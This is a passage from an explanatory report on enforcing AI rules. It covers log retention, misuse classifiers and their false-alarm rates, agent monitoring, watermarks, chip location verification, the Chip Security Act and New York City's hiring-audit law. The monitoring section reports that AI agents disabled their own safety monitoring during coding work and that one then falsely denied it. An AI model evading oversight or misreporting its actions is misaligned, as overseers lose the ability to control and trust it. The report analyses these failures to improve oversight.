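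Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text of the law, which requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. If a rejected job applicant first suspects discrimination after eight months, the logs that could serve as evidence may already have been deleted.

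### Screening and false alarms

People cannot read millions of logged conversations, so developers use classifiers to score each request or reply for signs of a breach. If the score passes a threshold, the service can refuse the request, block the reply or send the conversation to a person.

Agents need a broader check because steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions, which could lead it to delete data, for example. If the system finds a problem, it can stop the conversation and alert the customer, whose staff then compare what the agent did with what they wanted. The review runs while the agent works, so the agent may delete the data before the system stops it. Coverage also depends on how the customer connects to the model.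 Some connections get alerts but no automatic stopping, and one common type gets neither. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its documentation gives no error rates.

Those rates matter a great deal when breaches are rare. Suppose a service handles a million interactions a day, of which 100 are breaches. Its classifier catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other interactions.

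| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate use | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 210 people working eight-hour days, and each will see a real breach roughly once every two days. Perfect detection would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real and four or five people could review them all.

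Companies can get some of this benefit by having a slower, more careful model check the alarms first. If it keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones, but the company misses 14 breaches instead of 5. The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first and so dismiss fewer of the false alarms.

Real systems handle even larger volumes. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents has reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alarms for every ten million interactions.

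Missed breaches are harder to count than false alarms. In the example, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged interactions to find one missed breach. A regulator could better measure the detection rate by planting known breaches and counting how many the system catches.

Agents can also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety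 monitors* (2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation yet. A 95% detection rate is of little use if the agent can turn the detector off, so the monitor needs to run somewhere the agent cannot change.

### Identifiers for AI agents

When an AI agent sends a request to a website, the website's owner often cannot tell which company runs the agent or whom it is working for. Each request could include an identifier that names the agent, its operator and perhaps the model version, with a digital signature that the website could check. If the agent caused damage, the website's owner would know whom to contact and could block that agent without blocking others.

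Agent identifiers are still mostly an idea. Singapore's government and Google tested agents on public services for about four months and concluded that identity, authentication and permission systems may need to change because they were designed for human users, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026). Identifiers would work best for agents whose operators want websites to recognise them. An agent using stolen credentials, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face, would appear under somebody else's name.

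### Marks on AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, as Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the developers' section of a voluntary code on how to comply, according to the European Commission (2026).

Images and videos often carry their mark in metadata, which is information attached to the file, but a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how Google's SynthID-Text does this. The model draws several candidates for the next word or word fragment. A secret key, combined with the preceding text, gives each candidate a number, and a knockout tournament that favours higher numbers selects one. A detector with the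 same key recalculates the numbers for a finished text and averages them. If the average is higher than chance would produce, the text probably came from the model.

Anthropic announced in August that all new Claude models would use a watermark based on SynthID-Text. Users complained that it would damage the quality of Claude's writing and code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two other models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On code, one model lost three points of correctness and the other had no measurable loss. The detector did little better than chance on code, because code leaves a model few equally good choices. Rewording a text removes the watermark. The researchers could not test Claude because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

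Independent tests show that companies often do not mark images at all. Before the EU duty began, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% had adequate watermarking and 8% had adequate labelling of deepfakes.

Marks also have to reach the reader. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on five social platforms that had promised to label such content, and the platforms correctly labelled about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items, as described in its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

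Some of these failures began with the company whose tool generated the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, but that Meta did not seem to attach the standard metadata to content from its own AI site. Editing or uploading an image also often strips out the metadata, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). A label therefore depends on at least two companies, the developer and the platform, so a rule that binds only the developer can still leave content unlabelled.

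Compliance was still patchy after the law took effect. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that Indicator staff and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies in August 2026. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The testers used mainstream tools and made no serious attempt at deception, whereas a fraudster could choose a generator that adds no mark.

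### Incident reports

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to tell the developer and the authorities about risks and incidents. A useful report gives the model version, what happened, who was affected and what the company did next. Regulators can then look for the same fault elsewhere, which they could not do using one company's logs alone.

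But a company can report only the breaches it detects. The service with the imperfect classifier could report 95 breaches a day, while a competitor with the same 100 breaches and no monitoring might report none. If regulators or customers treat a high number of reported breaches as evidence that a company is unsafe, they will discourage monitoring. A regulator needs to know how thoroughly each company monitors its system before comparing their reports.

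### Detecting distillation

Some monitoring protects the developer's commercial position, for example by detecting distillation by rivals. Distillation means training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

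That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might look like a busy programmer's use. To find a campaign, a developer has to compare accounts for shared features such as similar prompts or coordinated timing. Anthropic's defences include classifiers, behavioural fingerprints, stricter account checks and data sharing with other developers, according to xskill's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a summary and repost of the announcement. Anthropic could evidently follow the campaign in some detail, since it saw MiniMax move almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

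Blocking these accounts might help Anthropic keep a lead in capability. The published numbers don't show how much the rivals' models gained from the exchanges, or how many other campaigns escaped detection. Still, the case shows that a developer can monitor use in sophisticated ways when it has a strong commercial reason. Anthropic was enforcing its terms of service and its regional limits on Claude's use. A developer has less reason to look as hard for breaches that would embarrass it.

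### Privacy and control of the logs

Logs can contain medical questions, business secrets and private messages, which staff could misuse or thieves could steal. Some of OpenAI's business customers therefore have an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, which limits what OpenAI stores. Safety alerts about their requests may come without a reason, so these customers have to work out what went wrong from their own records.

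Watermarks raise a different privacy problem. Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify a user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by checking which key matches, and that outsiders could not detect this. They have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of how it manages its keys could show whether it does.

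The case for keeping records is strongest for agents' consequential actions, such as payments and deletions, and weakest for the full text of every conversation. Companies can reduce the risk from stored conversations by keeping less text, deleting it sooner and restricting who can read it, but each of these steps makes it harder to investigate a breach discovered late.

The company under investigation usually holds the logs and decides, within the law, what to record. Even an honest company may lack the records somebody needs. Facchini later tried to confirm which OpenAI model had answered in September 2025, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far.

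A company could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body, which would make any later change to the log detectable. This would not reveal events that the company never logged. An investigator can find some of these missing events by comparing the developer's logs with its customer's, since both record the same requests. When a developer runs agents inside its own business, as OpenAI did in the cases where agents weakened its monitoring, there may be no customer with a second set of logs.

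## How can AI rules be checked and enforced through chips and data centres?

A company that runs AI agents inside its own business may hold the only logs of what they did. It has less control over evidence about its hardware, because other firms designed and made the chips and a utility supplies the electricity. With the right tools, a regulator could use evidence about the hardware to find out where a chip is, how heavily it is being used and perhaps what it is computing. Some proposed chips would also stop running if their owner broke a rule.

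Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, already offers software that verifies a chip's location, and the US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. But nobody has built a working chip that a regulator could trust to meter the training runs it performs.

### Why chips are a practical point of control

A developer can copy a model's weights to another country in hours at almost no cost, but a large training run needs thousands of physical chips, which somebody has to buy, ship, house and cool. Ansari notes that governments can therefore detect compute, deny it to particular buyers and measure it more effectively than they can with data or algorithms. Each chip is also valuable enough to be worth tracking. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a deal in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million, or about $37,500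 each.

Very few firms can make these chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. If these firms cooperated, a regulator could register every new AI chip at the factory.

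Chips that have already left the factory are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. It had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, the researcher Jacob Feldgoise tells Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. It could be sent elsewhere at any of these sales.

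### How to time a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one such system.

1. A trusted operator sets up "landmark" servers at known places near the main data-centre hubs.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
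3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is unique to it and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and did not record its answer earlier.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with the place where the chip is supposed to be.

Converting the delay into a distance relies on the speed of light. Signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the route adds delay.

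| Round trip | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

A cautious regulator would use the last column, since a smuggler could replace part of the fibre with a faster radio or laser link.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys a chip, and a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km away, times the chip's replies. A reply by fibre takes at least 3 milliseconds. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, a reply takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light. A valid reply in 5 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen.

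Delaying the chip's reply would not help the smuggler. An extra 20 milliseconds would turn the 26-millisecond reply into a 46-millisecond one and raise the maximum distance in fibre from 2,600 km to 4,600 km. The larger circle would still include Shenzhen, and the reply would be even further from the 5 milliseconds the smuggler needs. To make the chip look closer, the smuggler would have to shorten the signal's travel time, which is physically impossible.

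A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may just be busy. Some systems estimate a chip's position by assuming that a longer delay means a greater distance, so a smuggler can mislead them by adding delay. The safest systems use each reply time only to set an upper limit on the chip's distance.

The upper limit also determines where the landmark servers have to be, and chips near a border need one nearby. If the nearest forbidden territory is 600 km from a server, the regulator should accept only replies that take less than 4 milliseconds, because a signal at the speed of light could make the 1,200 km round trip in that time. Signals travel more slowly through fibre, so a legitimate chip would have to be within 400 km of the server to pass, and in practice somewhat closer.

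GPS is much more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

### Could a smuggler fake the reply?

A smuggler might put an ordinary computer close to the landmark server and have it answer for the chip. That computer doesn't have the chip's secret key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The trick works only if the smuggler can extract the key and copy it to the nearby computer.

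Someone who physically has the chip might manage that, according to Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses a similar idea for rented chips that don't let customers use the built-in key. It identifies each chip by the pattern of tiny delays between its parts, and combines this with network timing. With 167 landmarks, the method placed one Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer B200 within 44 km, where more landmarks were nearby. The results are encouraging for honest operators, but they come from two chips and provide little evidence of how often a well-funded smuggler would succeed.

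A chip in a box cannot respond to pings. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities used an older method for shipments, hiding tracking devices in those they considered likely to be diverted to China. Once chips are running, pings can track many more of them than hidden devices can.

### CSET's assessment

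The most thorough public assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged whether physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

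Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. For example, a video of a serial number could come from a different building, and inventory software may show only what its owner typed in.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This makes sense because inspectors have to travel to every site, while one set of servers can check chips across a region. The scenarios cover a very wide range of assumptions, but the result still comes from a model of smugglers' behaviour rather than observations of it.

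CSET describes the cost of a ping system as feasible but "non-trivial". Published estimates cover parts of the system. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) report that first set out the method in detail, put setup and maintenance below $1 million over several years, according to Ansari. Transformer reports that IAPS later estimated the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

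Even the higher figure is only about the price of 330 smuggled chips. It excludes the cost of updating the chips' firmware (their built-in software), staff time at every company that has to take part, and investigators to follow up alarms. These expenses could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

A failed ping is a lead, but it doesn't prove a crime. The chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a faulty connection. CSET therefore recommends physical inspections to investigate leads.

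Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of examining every one. If a company has lost 200 of its 10,000 chips and an inspector asks to see 100 at random, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of those 100 will be missing. This works only if the inspector chooses the chips and gives the company no time to find substitutes.

**Who should run the system.** CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. Otherwise the first buyer could report a resale and nobody would check on the second buyer. This body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The report also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, because a chip designer that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

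### The shortcomings CSET considers neglected

CSET concludes that pings would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention in the debate.

The most basic limit of location verification is its precision. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

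A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving a US cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China. In both cases, a location check would show the chip where it should be. A regulator needs customer records from cloud companies to catch forbidden rentals.

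Many chips also lack the necessary security features. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary, draws on CSET's report to compare three ways of adding the signature:

- **Software** is cheapest and least secure.
- **Hardware** is most secure but can't help with chips that companies have already sold.
- **Firmware** falls between the two, and is the option CSET recommends.

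R Street's main objection is that tracking could make chips less secure. The chip would do the signing in its trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to protect data even from the computer's owner. R Street argues that connecting this area to the network would defeat its purpose, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers.

This is a reasonable warning about bad designs, but it does not rule out the method. The host computer could pass the random number to the sealed area and send back the signature, so the area would not need its own network connection. Software experts told Reuters that location verification is possible without compromising a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. An attack that slowed the landmark servers would mostly cause false alarms, because delays make chips look further away. It could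 still help a smuggler by giving investigators too many alarms to check.

### What else hardware could check or stop

For export controls, the location of the chips matters most. A rule on large training runs, like the EU's, needs tools that show what the chips are doing. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The table shows the most relevant ones.

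| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Show who used how many chips, for how long | Now | Miss private data centres and runs split between companies |
| Account suspension | Cuts off a customer's computing power | Now | Customers can move to another country |
| Power monitoring | Finds large sites and estimates their activity | Now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
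| Workload classification | Separates AI training from other work | Now for honest customers | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguise |
| Physical inspection | Lets people examine chips and sites | Now | Needs many staff |
| Ping-based location | Limits how far away a chip can be | Near-term | Does not identify the user |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Research | No working prototype |
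| Proof of training | Confirms how a developer trained a model | Research | Methods are not yet both secure and efficient |
| Built-in licences | Make a chip seek permission to keep running | Research against determined attackers | Whoever issues licences gains great power |
| Remote off-switches | Slow or stop a chip after a breach | Research | Same problem, plus the risk of accidents |
| Network limits on chips | Stop owners from joining chips into large clusters | Speculative | Developers are learning to train over slow connections |

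Existing tools mostly observe activity from outside or rely on a company's cooperation. Tools that would work inside the chip, and so could work even if its owner doesn't cooperate, are still being researched. Location verification has advanced since Ansari's rating, as Nvidia's software now runs on more than 100,000 chips.

**Power monitoring** works best for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training on that many chips for a month would be enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It would use around 240,000 kilowatt-hours a day, just enough to be detected. By comparison, training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari.

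A developer could do the same run on 2,500 chips in four months at about 2.5 megawatts, and satellites might miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Monitoring chips at known locations does not become harder in the same way.

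**On-chip metering** would count operations directly, and Ansari describes three designs for it. The cheapest would adapt the activity counters already in Nvidia's H100, but Nvidia built these for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them through the firmware. A second design would use a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

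The third design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, it would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would evidently fit on the chip, but designing them, protecting them from attack and replacing the world's existing chips would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and a further 4 years for the new chips to become sufficiently common.

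**Licences and off-switches** could use the same blocks. Each chip would have an allowance of operations that falls as it works, and would need a newly signed licence when the allowance reached zero. For example, a chip performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would use up an allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> in about 29 days. A regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, which would then stop within a month even if nobody knew where it was. Ten thousand such chips would together reach the EU's threshold as their allowances ran out, so the regulator could ask questions before a longer run went ahead.

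In a milder version, an unlicensed chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed, so a 29-day job would take almost eight years.

The political problem may be harder to solve than the technical ones. A government that controlled the licences could shut down another country's AI developers, along with any hospitals and banks that used the same chips. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but Ansari finds no detailed design for this. A software fault or a stolen signing key could also disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

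**Proof of training** means replaying a developer's training record on computers that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography, would make this easier by confirming the record without revealing it, but Ansari explains that they are too inefficient for models of this size. Trusted execution environments could help by certifying what a chip ran, but current versions do not cover many AI chips working together, as the largest training runs require. Little had changed by December, when *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's overview by David (in Somerville) (2026), concluded that such tools were not ready to deploy.

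Ansari argues that these mechanisms should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. They don't have to be impossible to break. A company can probably open a sealed chip with enough time and money, but if doing so leaves a mark, an inspector can treat the mark as a breach. This again depends on somebody inspecting the chip in person.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The original bill covered chips in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The US already uses these categories to restrict high-performance chips.

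In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The bill would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which kinds are acceptable, and the requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

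| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

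If the March timetable becomes law in December 2026, the first requirement would apply by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until December 2030, and the department could decide not to require them.

Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks these periods are far too long and that audits should be random or at very short notice. The second point is hard to dispute, because a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The word "periodic" allows the department to accept audits on a fixed schedule.

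The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The March text is somewhat stricter and would require companies to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A chip that did not respond could therefore lead to a report even without other evidence of smuggling. The text would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

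Transformer notes that the bill does not require off-switches or secret access to the chips. An air-gapped data centre, which has no outside network connection, could not respond to pings but could use on-site audits instead.

The Chip Security Act is now close to passing as part of the annual US defence bill. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators released the combined text on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other export bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to a final vote in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress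 to pass the controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

### Is tracking untested?

The chip industry has opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

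Nvidia belongs to the association, but its engineers seem to have been more positive in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put the statement in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

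Nvidia's products are better evidence than Foster's recollection. Researchers had demonstrated a basic version of ping-based verification on the H100. Nvidia then developed Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for data-centre operators that reports the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. Voltgrid News reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that refused.

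This makes it hard to call the basic technology "infeasible", since Nvidia would hardly require its customers to use a tool it did not think would work. It is less clear that the tool could cover every controlled chip, because Nvidia supports the signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or older models. The 100,000 chips in the scheme are equivalent to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted across all makers.

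The objection that location checks are "untested" is stronger. The customers who chose to install Fleet Intelligence had little reason to cheat, but a smuggler would have a strong one. Engineers at chip companies disagree about how difficult cheating would be. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security firm Rambus said the problem of fake replies was "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". But Voltgrid News reports a warning that attackers with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

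Nvidia also has a commercial reason to be careful about what it says in public. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned the company about possible backdoors in its chips, and foreign customers may avoid hardware they think the US government can monitor. The industry's doubts may partly reflect worries about sales.

The bill does not depend on the outcome of this argument, since the Commerce Department could begin with inspections and add pings later. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods before BIS decides which to require. That trial period would be a good time to hire people to act as smugglers, give them real chips and a budget, and count how many chips they could move undetected.

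## What has happened where AI rules relied on audits?

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead of electronic location checks. Among AI rules that already rely on audits, New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record. It took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, and they must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

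### The test New York requires

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the men's ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

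Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, although a federal agency or a rejected candidate might then use the figure in a discrimination case.

When software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss bias among the top candidates. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The published audit would give women a ratio of 0.92 (48% divided by 52%). If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.25, which the audit would not include.

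### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The rates were similar among the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

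The researchers say they cannot show from these numbers that any particular employer broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, or may use it without having heard of the law. It may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it has kept private, have sent its notices by email or post, or have put the documents where the students could not find them. Only some of these would be breaches. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

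The main cause is how the city defines the software the law covers. An employer is covered if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same product and have different duties because their managers use it differently. Outsiders cannot see how a manager weighs a score. When the researchers emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

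Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than withholding it. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a year is $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost much more. Several auditors said in a related study that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. If employers mostly hide bad results, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

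The law did change some behaviour. One employer said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, though it still used the software elsewhere. Nobody knows whether its human recruiters discriminate less than the software.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

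That can be consistent with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios, covering each sex, each racial group and combinations of the two. If an audit has 30 ratios and each has a 2% chance of being below 0.8, there is about a 45% chance that at least one will be. A single low ratio may also be due to chance if the group is small.

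Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. Suppose the example with 100 men and 100 women also had 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120 = 0.33 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the software selected all 20 instead, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure is 28%.

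Some audits hardly tested the software. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer may also post an audit that pools data from several companies using the same product, even if little or none of the data is its own.

### What the city did with its powers

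The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 report called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State reviewers looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The city has not confirmed the problems, and one company may have several. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

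If all 17 were real breaches, the city caught about 6% of them. At that rate, an employer risking the maximum yearly fine of $547,500 would have an expected fine of about $32,000, and only if the city chose to review it.

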